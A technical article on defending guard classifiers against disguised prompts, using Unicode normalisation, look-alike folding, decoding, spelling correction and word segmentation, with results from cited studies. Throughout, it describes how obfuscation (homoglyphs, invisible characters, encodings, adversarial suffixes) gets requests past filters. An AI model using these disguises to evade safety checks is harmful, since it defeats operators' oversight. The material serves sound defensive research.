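# Grammar checking and word segmentation as defences against disguised adversarial text

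## How disguised text gets past a filter

Grammar checking and word segmentation, two techniques from ordinary language software, can also help protect large language models from disguised requests. Companies that run these models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, do not want them to answer every request. Many operators therefore use a guard classifier, a separate and usually much smaller model that labels each prompt (the text a user submits) safe or unsafe before it reaches the main model. Someone who wants a forbidden answer can disguise, or obfuscate, the request so that the classifier mislabels it but the main model can still interpret it. Defences restore the hidden words, find where words begin and end, or flag text that breaks the patterns of normal language.

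### One string, two readers

Each model has a tokenizer, which cuts a prompt into units called tokens and replaces each with a number, so neither model receives the prompt as letters. *Tokenizer*, a documentation page from Hugging Face, a company that publishes widely used language-model software, lists four steps. A normaliser rewrites variant characters into a standard form, a second component splits the text roughly into words, a third cuts the words into tokens, and a fourth adds any special markers the model expects. The normaliser may put everything in lower case or apply one of the standard forms of Unicode, the system that gives every character a numeric code. Hugging Face's *Components* says the normaliser is optional, so two tokenizers can differ from the first step.

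Most current language models split words into tokens by byte-pair encoding. As *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it, training starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. A new text then goes through the same merges in the same order, so the same text always yields the same tokens. Common words tend to become single tokens. "Report" is probably one token in most vocabularies, while the rare "reprot" will usually be split into several. These tokens also do not cross spaces, so the space in "rep ort" prevents the model from using the word's usual token.

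In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) replaced each letter in a 613-character English passage with the letter three places later in the alphabet. GPT-4o's tokenizer split the original into 128 tokens and the enciphered version into 294.

A guard classifier has its own tokenizer and training data, and far less capacity than the model it protects. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptGuard 2, a Meta classifier with versions of 86 million and 22 million parameters, whereas the models behind such guards commonly have billions. Its designers changed its tokenization to resist inserted spaces. It reads only 512 tokens at once, and Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation recommends splitting longer prompts and scanning the segments in parallel. A disguise that doubles the number of tokens halves the text that fits in this window. Other guards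 are themselves language models, such as Llama Guard 2, which *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) treats as a binary classifier with the labels "safe" and "unsafe".

Training widens the gap between what a filter inspects and what the model can read. In *SoK*, a catalogue of prompt injections (texts that trick a model into obeying an attacker's instructions), Damianakis and Psounis (2026) identify this gap as the weakness in defences. They argue that detectors often handle only plain English, while the main model has learned to read encoded, translated and reworded text as well.

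Zheng and colleagues measured how well models cope with broken tokens. They kept the characters of each prompt the same and changed only how they were split into tokens, which isolates the effect of tokenization. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its normal performance when the splits were random and 90.8% when every character was a separate token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct kept 73.1% and 62.0%. Stronger models coped better. The experiment included no guard classifiers, but if the same ranking holds for them, disguised text will confuse a small guard model before it confuses the stronger model it protects. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models treat the odd splits as misspellings, and that instruction-tuned models answer fluently anyway while models without that training start to imitate the supposed mistakes.

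Models that can read disguised text still answer less accurately when they have to do so. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, swapped two neighbouring letters in a tenth of the words of each prompt. The accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B on school arithmetic problems fell from 84.5% to 56.9%. GPT-5.4 with its reasoning mode off fell less, from 90.8% to 85.8% on average over four benchmarks. Heavier disguises reduce accuracy more. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, tried two attacks that scatter a request over several places and also disguise the answer. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions without the attacks, and 32.3% and 49% with them. An attacker who disguises a request too thoroughly therefore gets a worse answer, but the gap between the last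 two scores suggests that some disguises do much less damage than others.

A better small filter might not be able to close the gap for every model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a standard kind of cryptographic assumption, there are models for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell all harmful prompts from harmless ones. The models in the proof are contrived, and the result doesn't estimate how often real filters fail.

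Another response is to give the guard access to the main model's internal activations. Cunningham and colleagues do this with linear probes, which are very small classifiers that take the activations as input. A probe works from the same tokens as the model, so no mismatch between tokenizers can arise. Their system runs a probe on all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier and evaluates the prompt and answer together. A business that rents a model over a network normally cannot access its activations, so checking the text itself is the practical option.

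### Altered surfaces and added suffixes

The term "adversarial text" often covers two different problems. In one, the attacker alters the surface of a readable message. In the other, the attacker leaves the request in plain words and appends an adversarial suffix, a string found by automated search that makes the model more likely to comply. Damianakis and Psounis classify both as obfuscation, which suits a catalogue of attacks. A defender needs to treat them differently, because an altered message has original wording to restore, unlike a meaningless suffix.

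The harmless sentence "please send the report today" can illustrate both.

| Alteration | Result | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters (homoglyphs) | pleаse send the repоrt todаy | Three letters are Cyrillic |
| Digits for letters | pl3ase s3nd the r3port t0day | Digits resemble the letters they replace |
| Invisible characters | ple·ase se·nd the rep·ort today | Each dot marks a character that a screen would not show |
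| Misspellings | plaese sned the reprot today | Neighbouring letters changed places |
| Spaces removed | pleasesendthereporttoday | No word boundaries remain |
| Spaces added | p l e a s e s e n d t h e r e p o r t t o d a y | Every letter stands alone |
| Spaces misplaced | plea sesend there port today | The letters are intact, the boundaries wrong |
| Encoding | sohdvh vhqg wkh uhsruw wrgdb | Each letter moved three places along the alphabet |
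| Adversarial suffix | please send the report today ]] lamp;; vora {= tickQ | The sentence is intact; the string after it is an invented stand-in with no effect |

A person can read most of these with little effort, and the first looks normal. To a program it is a different string, because a Cyrillic "а" and a Latin "a" have different codes. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, notes that the standard Unicode procedure for breaking characters into their parts does not turn one into the other, so its software uses an explicit list to replace look-alikes.

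Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024) recount in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* that early adversarial suffixes were gibberish. A filter could reject them for their high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Later search methods also rewarded readability and produced suffixes that pass such filters.

Different checks detect different alterations. A character check examines character codes and can find mixed alphabets, invisible characters or digits inside words. A word-boundary check compares the spaces with where words should end. Spelling and grammar checkers flag errors as they do in a word processor. A statistical check measures how unusual the whole text is, for instance by its perplexity or by its number of characters per token, which is the basis of Zychlinski and Kainan's filter. The entries in the table are expectations based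 on how each check works, not measurements.

| Kind of text | Characters | Word boundaries | Spelling | Grammar | Statistical oddity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | yes | no | yes | sometimes | yes |
| Digits for letters | yes | no | yes | sometimes | yes |
| Invisible characters | yes | no | usually | sometimes | yes |
| Misspellings | no | no | usually | sometimes | sometimes |
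| Spaces removed | no | yes | yes | sometimes | sometimes |
| Spaces added or misplaced | no | yes | sometimes | usually | usually |
| Encoding | sometimes | sometimes | yes | sometimes | yes |
| Gibberish suffix | sometimes | sometimes | usually | usually | yes |
| Readable suffix | no | no | no | sometimes | rarely |
| Fluent harmful request | no | no | no | no | no |

Some of the weaker entries come from real words in the wrong place. A dictionary accepts "there port" because both are words, and only a check that considers the neighbouring words can flag it. Others arise because honest text can look disguised. For example, "mp3" contains a digit, and a message that quotes a Russian name mixes alphabets. To catch several kinds of disguise, an operator will need several checks. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends three lightweight ones: compare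 each input with its normalised version, count the invisible characters, and monitor the number of tokens per character.

The last row shows the limit of the whole approach, since a harmful request in correct, idiomatic English has no surface errors to detect. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a 2024 contest in which participants tried to extract a secret from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. It sorts the successful attacks into four classes, three of which are neutralised by normalising the input. The fourth still works because it relies on meaning.

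### Detection, recovery and judgement

A program can be good at detecting that a text is abnormal but bad at recovering what it says. Zhu and colleagues built a defence that is given only the corrupted prompt and has to find the damaged words and repair them. Its detector reached an F1 score of 0.77 to 0.81 (F1 combines missed words and false alarms into one figure, and 1 is perfect). The repair step restored the original word only 67 to 70% of the time, with a false-repair rate of 22 to 25%. In tests on four models and two tasks, the repairs did not significantly improve the model's answers in any of the eight combinations, and in one they made the answers worse.

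Replacing a damaged word with the wrong word is worse than leaving it unrepaired, because the replacement changes the meaning and removes the evidence of damage. Some damage leaves no evidence in the first place. A dictionary check cannot detect that "send 3 copies" has become "send 4 copies". When Zhu and colleagues supplied the correct tokens for the damaged words in arithmetic problems, accuracy returned to normal on all four models, so the errors came from lost information and not from the models' reasoning. These results probably overstate the difficulty for a safety filter, which needs the gist of a request but can often do without an exact quantity. However, the study used random typing errors, and an attacker can choose which words to damage.

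Neither detecting abnormal text nor recovering the original words shows whether a prompt is harmful. All nine altered versions of "please send the report today" are abnormal, so a detector that blocks abnormal text would block them all, along with messages from hurried typists and people writing in a second language. Recovery lets the operator avoid this by restoring the text to a form the guard classifier can process, provided that the classifier checks it before it reaches the main model. Without that check, the program would help an attacker by turning a disguised harmful request into clear English.

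Damianakis and Psounis follow the same order when labelling attacks by hand. Annotators decode any hidden text first, because the other tests must be applied to the decoded instruction. Their counts suggest that obfuscated attacks usually use other techniques too, since only 4 of the 252 attack templates that used obfuscation relied on it alone.

Decoding a gibberish suffix yields nothing, so the defender can instead cut it off or reject the prompt because of it. The defender must still judge the meaning of the plain request that remains.

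### Measuring success and error

Three measures recur in research on these defences. Suppose an operator tests a detector on 1,000 harmless prompts and 100 disguised attacks. The detector flags 20 of the harmless prompts, so its false positive rate is 2%. It flags 80 of the attacks, so its detection rate (or recall) is 80%. The other 20 attacks reach the main model, which refuses nine, misunderstands five and produces the forbidden output for six. The attack success rate is 6 of the 100 attacks, or 6%.

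The attack success rate depends on the main model as much as on the detector, so the detection rate alone is not enough to calculate it. If the model had refused all twenty, the attack success rate would have been zero with the same detector. In the contest data on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, a defence with three layers (instructions to the model, a conventional program and a second language model) reduced the attack success rate from about 90% to between 15 and 25%.

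A detection rate also means little without the false positive rate, since a detector that flags every prompt catches every attack. Chennabasappa and colleagues therefore report how many attacks PromptGuard catches when its threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. On Meta's private set of English prompts, the first version caught 21.2% of attacks and the larger model of the second version caught 97.5%. The two scored almost the same on a measure that averages over all possible thresholds, 0.987 for the first and 0.98 for the second, but an operator has to pick one threshold. These figures come from a fixed collection of attacks, and an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the attack to suit it, may do better.

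Wrongly flagging even 1% of harmless prompts can be too much for a busy service. If it receives a million harmless prompts a day, that means 10,000 false flags. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. At 0.05%, a million prompts would produce 500 flags.

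## Restoring disguised characters and misspelled words

The first step in repairing a disguised prompt is to restore altered characters, because fixed rules can undo many of the changes without guessing. Correcting misspellings comes later because it requires choosing among several possible words.

### Cleaning characters step by step

One sentence can contain several disguises. In the example below, the dot marks an invisible character, the "s" of "send" is a full-width letter (a wide form used in East Asian typesetting), the last letter of "the" is Cyrillic, and a digit replaces a letter in "report".

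| Step | Text after the step |
|---|---|
| Original input | ple·ase ｓend thе r3port |
| Remove invisible characters | please ｓend thе r3port |
| Apply Unicode normalisation (NFKC) | please send thе r3port |
| Fold look-alike letters | please send the r3port |
| Map digits and symbols to letters | please send the report |

Unicode assigns every character to a category, and most invisible characters belong to the category "format". This category includes zero-width spaces, soft hyphens and the marks that control text direction. The cleaning software in *DeBERTa-ConPara* deletes the whole category, which is safer than deleting a list of known characters. It still misses variation selectors, which change the appearance of the preceding character, because Unicode classes them as combining marks. Deletion also damages some legitimate text. Persian uses a zero-width character inside ordinary words,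 and many emoji consist of simpler emoji joined by an invisible character.

NFKC, one of Unicode's standard normalization forms, replaces characters that Unicode treats as versions of another character, so the full-width "ｓ" becomes "s" and the single character "ﬁ" becomes two letters. It also joins a letter and a separate accent into one character. Because it discards formatting, it can change the meaning of a text, as when 2⁵ becomes 25. The remaining two steps use lookup tables, one for look-alike letters and one for digits and symbols that people write in place of letters.

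Invisible characters should be removed before NFKC normalisation, because one between an "e" and its accent prevents NFKC from joining them. Normalising before folding keeps the table of look-alikes short. For example, NFKC converts Unicode's bold mathematical Greek alpha to an ordinary Greek alpha, which the table can then convert to a Latin "a". If folding came first, the Greek alpha would remain in the text unless the table had a separate entry for the bold letter.

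*DeBERTa-ConPara* first replaces look-alike characters with plain letters, using a table that covers full-width and stylised letters as well as Cyrillic and Greek ones. Its software then converts typographic quotation marks and dashes to plain ones, strips accents, deletes invisible characters and collapses repeated spaces. Running the software a second time changes nothing. This property is useful to test for, because any change on the second run would mean that the first had left in something it should have removed.

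### Look-alikes that normalisation misses

NFKC does not change the Cyrillic "е" in the example, because Unicode encodes it as a separate letter. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) measured how this affects a classifier. The classifier was meant to detect machine-written text rather than jailbreaks, so an attack succeeded when machine-written text passed as human. They tested a single detector, based on the 2019 language model RoBERTa, on English texts.

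Replacing 5% of the characters with look-alikes let 13% of the texts pass, and replacing 20% let 41% pass. The figure was still 41% with NFKC, a form of Unicode normalisation, but fell to 2% when Creanga and Dinu added a table of common confusable characters.

The comparison is more reliable than the individual figures because the detector was badly calibrated. At its default setting, it also labelled 76.3% of formal human texts as machine-written. The same researchers chose both the look-alikes for the attack and the entries for the table, so the 2% may not hold for characters that the table omits.

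The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, publishes a table of several thousand confusable characters. The table is meant for comparing strings, such as checking whether two web addresses look the same. It works badly for cleaning text because it maps "m" to "rn", so "modem" and "modern" both become "rnodern". An operator who wants readable output needs a table that maps only letters from other alphabets to Latin ones.

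A table that replaces look-alike letters with Latin ones would garble a genuine message in Russian. A program can avoid this by converting letters only inside words that mix alphabets, but it will miss words that consist entirely of look-alikes. The Cyrillic string "сору", for example, looks like the English word "copy" and contains no Latin letter. It is also a form of the Russian word for litter, so a dictionary cannot show which word was meant. The program would have to consider the language of the neighbouring words.

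### Cleaning the input and cleaning the training data

Developers can clean the texts a classifier is trained on as well as the texts it later judges. *DeBERTa-ConPara* tested these choices separately, again on the detection of machine-written English text. It used RAID, a benchmark with twelve versions of each text, most of them altered. The table gives the share of machine-written texts that the classifier caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written ones.

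| Training texts | Texts to be judged | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | Raw | 79.48% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.78% |
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 94.52% |
| Raw | Cleaned | 96.57% |

A classifier trained only on cleaned texts caught just 11.05% of raw texts with look-alike letters and 1.12% of those with zero-width spaces. Training on raw texts raised these figures to 85.78% and 73.80%. Cleaning the input as well raised both to 96.98%, the same as for unaltered text.

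Cleaning turns an altered training text back into its original. The software that removes duplicates then deletes it, so the classifier never learns what an altered text looks like. In a sample of 1,892 RAID texts, only 1,223 distinct texts remained after cleaning, a loss of 35.4%.

The evidence for cleaning the input is stronger than the evidence against cleaning the training data. When the input was clean, training on raw rather than cleaned data raised the score by only about two points, but three training runs that differed only in their random starting point were up to 10.68 points apart. An operator who installs a ready-made guard classifier can clean its input without retraining it, but cannot change its training data. On two collections without disguised text, cleaning the input made no measurable difference.

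However, the benefit was narrow, because the differences between the four versions came almost entirely from look-alike letters and zero-width spaces. *DeBERTa-ConPara* describes its software as only partly effective against misspellings and against digits in place of letters, and the five cleaning steps include neither a dictionary nor a digit table. All the texts were in English, so the results do not show how stripping accents would affect a classifier that also handles French or Vietnamese.

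### Alterations the developers had not planned for

The cleaning software in these two studies faced alterations that its developers already knew about. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) instead finalised their program before testing it on other attacks. They recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of the code to show that they had not changed it afterwards. However, they knew that the other attacks existed, because they had written all of them before the experiments began.

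The target was Laya, an open model that reads a text and picks one of several named options, such as the mood of a customer's message. Laya doesn't generate text, so this study does not concern jailbreaks either. Some attacks added a sentence to steer the model towards the attacker's option. Others changed only the characters, and succeeded if the model answered incorrectly where it would otherwise have been right. The test had 566 synthetic items.

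The program removed zero-width spaces, replaced Cyrillic look-alikes inside Latin words with the Latin letters they resemble, collapsed repeated words, and deleted sentences that matched a list of known attack phrases. Khan and P also wrote a broader program with the full list of attacks in mind. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against a fine-tuned version of Laya.

| Attack | No cleaning | Program fixed in advance | Program written with the attack list in mind |
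|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences of known kinds | 22.9% | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Sentences of new kinds | 36.8% | 27.0% | 15.5% |
| New character alterations | 34.9% | 23.7% | 1.5% |

The program fixed in advance cut the success of known sentence attacks by 72%, of new sentence attacks by only 27%, and of new character alterations by about a third. Khan and P point out that the 1.5% figure for the broader program is not a fair test result, because they knew which attacks it would face.

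Nevertheless, a developer can learn from the 1.5% how to write a better program. The broader program applies NFKC, deletes variation selectors and all format and control characters, and folds both Greek and Cyrillic look-alikes. A developer could have taken nearly all of these rules from the Unicode standard without seeing an attack. Unicode has a finite list of characters, and rules for whole categories can cover much of it, whereas there is no comparable list of the sentences an attacker could write.

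Neither program measurably reduced the fine-tuned model's accuracy on unaltered items, including 120 in languages other than English.

Khan and P also estimated how often an attacker would succeed by trying 34 new attacks on each item and keeping the best one. None of the 34 relied on altering characters alone. Against the program fixed in advance, the average attack succeeded on 18.3% of items, while choosing the best of the 34 for each item succeeded on 84.2%. Without any cleaning, the latter figure was 87.0%, so the program gave almost no protection against a persistent attacker who uses words.

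Training on attacked examples had the opposite strengths. It cut the success rate of new sentence attacks from 33.4% to 3.4%, but lowered the rate for new character alterations by only about 3 points. Raw training data helped much more against look-alikes in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, perhaps because it included the same alterations as the test, and far more of them. Cleaning seems to be the better defence against character alterations that are missing from the training data.

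### Decoding hidden text

Some disguises replace the whole text with a code. Base64, a common way of sending data over the internet, writes any data with letters, digits and two symbols. In Base64, "send the report" becomes "c2VuZCB0aGUgcmVwb3J0".

A program can recognise such a string by its characters and length, but it should also check that the decoded result is readable. For example, the word "test" fits the pattern but decodes to bytes that are not valid text.

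A program has to decode the text before mapping digits to letters. If it first changes each "0" in the string above to "o" and the "3" to "e", the decoded text starts with "send hhe rep" and ends in nonsense. Lowercasing the string would do even more damage. Invisible characters and look-alikes should be gone before decoding, because a single one can stop the program from recognising the code.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured jailbreaks in *DecipherGuard*. They placed a decoding layer in front of Llama Guard 3, a guard classifier with 8 billion parameters. The layer first tries to decode the prompt as Base64. If that fails, a language detector checks whether the prompt is in Zulu, which attackers have used because safety training rarely covers it. If it is, a translation program turns it into English. For all other prompts, the layer shifts the letters along the alphabet by each possible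 distance until the detector recognises English. It tries a shift of zero first, so plain English passes through unchanged.

On its own, Llama Guard 3 blocked 81.64% of undisguised harmful requests, but 2.55% of those in Base64, 4.84% of those with shifted letters and 32.73% of those in Zulu. With the decoding layer and some additional training, it blocked 98.74% of the Base64 requests, 84.91% of those with shifted letters and 76.33% of those in Zulu.

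Yang and colleagues also tested the two improvements separately, on ten kinds of attack that included these three.

| Guard | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 alone | 57.65% |
| With decoding | 76.23% |
| With additional training | 92.31% |
| With both | 94.05% |

If decoding made no difference to the other seven kinds, it must have raised the average for the three disguises from about 13% to about 75%. That is close to what the classifier achieves on undisguised requests, which suggests that decoding removes most of the advantage of the disguise. The additional training used examples of all ten attacks, which may explain why decoding added less than two points after it. An operator can decode without examples of attacks, but has to know the code.

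With decoding, the false positive rate stayed at about 0.1% on 2,000 harmless instructions, a figure calculated from a score that combines blocked attacks and false alarms. However, ordinary instructions seldom contain encoded data, so the test does not measure how often the layer would garble a harmless file or a long web link.

The layer added 37.7 milliseconds to the classifier's 333. Nearly all of the added time came from shifting letters, since each shift requires another run of the language detector. Only the translation step uses an external service, Google's.

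The layer handles only one code per prompt, because a prompt that decodes as Base64 skips the remaining checks. A more thorough program would repeat the process on its own output until nothing changes, and would limit the number of rounds so that an attacker cannot keep it running.

A wrong decoding can also destroy the evidence a guard relies on. Shavit (2026), in *Recursive Language Models for Jailbreak Detection*, avoids this by passing both the original and the decoded text on for screening. Shavit, who works for the security company Silverfort, measured only the complete procedure, so the contribution of this step is unknown. Screening both versions is still sound practice for every uncertain repair. The second check adds little computation if few prompts contain anything to repair.

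The operator must also decide whether the main model receives the cleaned text or the original. If it receives the cleaned text, the guard and the model process the same characters, but a user's question about 2⁵ becomes one about 25. If it receives the original, the guard may have approved something different from what the model processes. One compromise is to delete invisible characters from the text sent to both, and make riskier changes, such as converting superscripts, only in an extra copy for the guard. The guard then checks both versions.

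### Digits and symbols with several readings

Fixed rules stop working when a symbol can stand for more than one letter. The digit 3 usually means "e", but 1 can mean "i" or "l". If a text contains k symbols with two readings each, it has 2^k possible readings. "F111", for example, has eight, from "fiii" to "flll". Only "fill" is an ordinary English word, so a dictionary is enough to resolve it. "F1at" has just two readings, but "fiat" and "flat" are both words. The program could choose "flat" because it is more common, or because a nearby word such as "rent" suggests it.

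The number of possible strings doubles with each ambiguous symbol, so twenty symbols produce 1,048,576. A program can avoid most of the work by handling each word separately. If the twenty symbols fall in ten words, two in each, every word has four readings and the program needs to look up only 40. To take context into account, it can score each pair of neighbouring readings. If the ten words are consecutive, there are nine pairs of neighbouring words with 16 scores each, and a standard algorithm finds the best sequence from these 144 scores.

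A digit may also stand for itself, and this third reading raises the number of combinations from 2^k to 3^k. "Send 10 copies" must not become "send lo copies" or "send io copies". A program can guard against such errors by changing a string only if the string mixes digits with letters, is not in the dictionary, and would become a dictionary word. This rule protects "mp3" if the dictionary lists it, but it could still turn an unlisted product name into an ordinary word.

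### Spelling correction as a noisy channel

Spelling correctors rank candidates in a similar way. The classic method treats a misspelling as a message that has passed through a noisy channel: the writer meant a word w, and an error turned it into the observed string x. The corrector looks for the word with the highest probability given that string, P(w | x). By Bayes' rule, this equals P(w) × P(x | w) / P(x). The last term is the same for every candidate, so the corrector can ignore it and choose the word w that maximises

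P(w) × P(x | w).

P(w) is the probability of the word in ordinary text, and P(x | w) is the probability that someone who means w will write x.

The string "sned" could be a misspelling of "send" or "seed". If "send" makes up one in 5,000 words of ordinary text, and people swap its middle letters one time in 1,000, the product is one in 5 million. If "seed" makes up one in 20,000 words, and people type "n" for its first "e" one time in 100,000, the product is one in 2 billion. With these invented figures, "send" is 400 times as likely.

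To find candidates, the corrector uses edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one string into another. Many correctors count a swap of two neighbouring letters as one change. A string of n letters then has the following candidates one step away:

| Change | Number of strings |
|---|---|
| Delete a letter | n |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | n − 1 |
| Replace a letter | 26n |
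| Insert a letter | 26(n + 1) |
| Total | 54n + 25 |

For "reprot", a spelling corrector generates 349 strings that are one edit away. The number of different strings is slightly lower, because the count includes duplicates and replacements of a letter with itself. The corrector keeps the strings that are in its dictionary and ranks them. About 130,000 strings are two edits away. A computer can still check these quickly, but more of them are real words, so the choice is less certain. Joined words and letters separated by spaces need a different method, because the corrector must first find where each word begins and ends.

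Both probabilities are based on ordinary writing, which causes two problems for a safety filter. An attacker can make changes that ordinary typists rarely make, so P(x | w) may be misleading. And because P(w) is higher for common words, the corrector may replace a rare technical term with an everyday word, even if the rare term should have triggered the filter.

### Spelling correction against deliberate errors

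Many attacks on older text classifiers used the same edits that a spelling corrector tries to reverse. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) lists five alterations used in the main character-level methods: swapping, scrambling, deleting, inserting and replacing characters. Each of these except scrambling is a single step of edit distance.

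Spelling correction cannot reverse a change that leaves no misspelling. In *TextBugger*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) showed that small changes to words could mislead commercial classifiers of sentiment and abusive language. Some changes replaced a whole word with a near-synonym, such as "silly" for "foolish". A spelling checker reportedly corrected fewer than 10% of these substitutions. This weakness matters less for a guard that interprets both words correctly, since the meaning of the text has hardly changed.

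In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) placed a neural network in front of the classifier to recognise misspelled words. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between them. Swapping inner letters does not change this representation, so "reprot" and "report" look identical. "Trial" and "trail" also look identical, and the network has to use the rest of the sentence to tell them apart. When it does not recognise a word, it can leave the word unchanged, replace it with a neutral one or pass it to a second network with a larger vocabulary.

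They tested the defence on a film-review sentiment classifier based on BERT, an earlier relative of RoBERTa. Changing one well-chosen character per review lowered the classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and the defence restored it to 75%. The defence worked better than ordinary spelling checkers and better than training the classifier on misspelled examples.

More accurate word recognition did not always give better protection, because protection also depended on how many different outputs an attacker could produce by altering a single word. A recogniser that maps every unknown string to the same neutral word gives the attacker fewer options than one that guesses a new word each time, even if some of the guesses are right.

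Results with recent language models are less encouraging, as the repairs that Zhu and colleagues tested did not significantly improve the models' answers. This may be partly because large models already cope with many misspellings, so a correct repair helps little and a wrong one can still do harm. The smaller version of BERT, with 110 million parameters, is much closer in size to a guard such as PromptGuard 2 than to a chat model. Spelling correction might therefore help a guard more than it helps the chat model it protects, although neither study included a guard classifier.

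## Recovering word boundaries

A spelling corrector compares strings with dictionary words one at a time, so it cannot repair "pleasesendthereporttoday", where every letter is correct but the spaces are missing. Word segmentation programs work out where each word begins and ends, and they have everyday uses too. AIMA Exercises' *Natural Language Processing*, part of a set of exercises for an artificial intelligence textbook, asks students to write one to divide strings such as web addresses.

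### Dividing a string with a dictionary

A string of n letters has n − 1 gaps between letters, and each gap may or may not be a word boundary, so there are 2^(n−1) possible divisions. "Pleasesendthereporttoday" has 24 letters, 23 gaps and 8,388,608 divisions. Each additional letter doubles the number, so a program cannot list all the divisions of even a short paragraph.

The word-break algorithm avoids the list through dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem first and stores the answers. It moves through the string from left to right and records which positions it can reach with complete dictionary words. The start, position 0, counts as reachable. A later position i is reachable if some earlier position j is reachable and the letters between j and i form a dictionary word.

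Suppose the string is "sendthereport" and the dictionary contains only "send", "the", "there", "port" and "report". The algorithm can reach four positions after the start.

| Position | Text so far | Last word |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | send | "send", from position 0 |
| 7 | sendthe | "the", from position 4 |
| 9 | sendthere | "there", from position 4 |
| 13 | sendthereport | "report", from position 7, or "port", from position 9 |

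Position 13 is the end of the string, so the whole string can be split into dictionary words. The program then follows the last column backwards and finds two divisions, "send the report" and "send there port". The 13 letters have 4,096 possible divisions but only 91 substrings, and the program looks up each substring at most once. If the longest word in the dictionary has L letters, a string of n letters needs at most n × L lookups.

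This version of the algorithm fails completely if even one word is missing from the dictionary, because the program cannot reach the end of the text. A larger dictionary reduces that risk but allows more wrong divisions. Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, used an English list of 466,551 words that includes "leke", "sike" and "yike". With such a list, a program can divide many strings into listed words even though no one would read them as English.

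### Choosing the most probable division

To choose among several divisions, a program can multiply the probabilities of the words in each one. The product of many small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately, so programs add logarithms instead. Let s[j..i] be the letters between positions j and i, P the probability of a word in ordinary text, and best(i) the highest score for the first i letters. Then best(0) = 0, and for later positions

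best(i) = max over j < i of [best(j) + log P(s[j..i])].

The formula works because every division ends in some word, and the letters before that word must themselves be divided in the best way. *A First Look at Google’s N-Gram Corpus* (2012) starts from the other end, trying each possible first word and adding the best division of the rest. Norvig (2009) published a short program that stores the result for each string it has divided, so it never divides the same string twice. The number of lookups is still at most n × L. For a prompt of 10,000 letters and a longest word of 20 letters, that is 200,000 lookups, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second.

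The string "nowhere" has three plausible divisions. The probabilities below are invented.

| Division | Calculation | Probability | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| now here | 0.001 × 0.001 | 0.000001 | −6.00 |
| no where | 0.002 × 0.0008 | 0.0000016 | −5.80 |
| nowhere | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | −4.70 |

After two letters, the best score is −2.70, for "no". After three, it is −3.00, for "now". At the end of the string, the program compares three totals: −2.70 − 3.10 for "no where", −3.00 − 3.00 for "now here", and −4.70 for "nowhere". It chooses "nowhere", which is 12.5 times as probable as "no where" and 20 times as probable as "now here". "Nowhere" is far rarer than any of the four shorter words, but each additional word multiplies the probability by another small number. The method therefore tends to favour a few long words over many short ones.

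A word that never occurs in the data would have a probability of zero, which would rule out every division that contains it. Programs therefore give unknown strings a very small probability. A common choice is 10 / (N × 10^L), where N is the number of words in the data and L is now the length of the unknown string. If the data contain a trillion words, an unknown string of four letters gets a probability of 10^−15, and one of eight letters gets 10^−19. The probability has to shrink as the string gets longer. Otherwise, the program could treat an entire prompt as a single unknown word and apply the small probability only once.

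This penalty can break up names. For example, if "mark" makes up one in 5,000 words of ordinary text, the program will split the invented company name "Brelmark". As a single unknown word, "brelmark" has a probability of 10^−19, while "brel mark" has a probability of 10^−15 × 0.0002, or 2 × 10^−19. Under this formula, the program splits a known word of L letters from the end of an unknown string whenever the known word's probability is above 10^−L. A milder penalty for each letter would keep more names whole but leave more joined words undivided.

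### Adding context

Someone who writes "wearenowhere" could mean "we are nowhere" or "we are now here", which are close to opposites. "We are" contributes the same factor to both scores, so "nowhere" again scores higher and the program chooses it, even if the writer meant "now here".

Bigram probabilities, which measure how often one word follows another, let the program take context into account. Suppose, again with invented figures, that "now" follows "are" with a probability of 0.004, "here" follows "now" with a probability of 0.01, and "nowhere" follows "are" with a probability of 0.00002. "Now here" then scores 0.004 × 0.01 = 0.00004, twice as much as "nowhere", and the program divides the sentence as the writer intended. The same division would be wrong if the writer had meant "we are nowhere". Both sentences are good English, and nobody can tell from the letters alone which one the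 writer meant.

The surrounding words can show whether to read "nowhere" or "now here". In "wearenowherenearthestation", the next word is "near", which is common after "nowhere" and rare after "here". When the text is too short for this, the program can keep the two or three best-scoring divisions at each position and pass several versions of the full text to the guard classifier. The guard then has to run once for each version, so this makes sense only when the scores are close.

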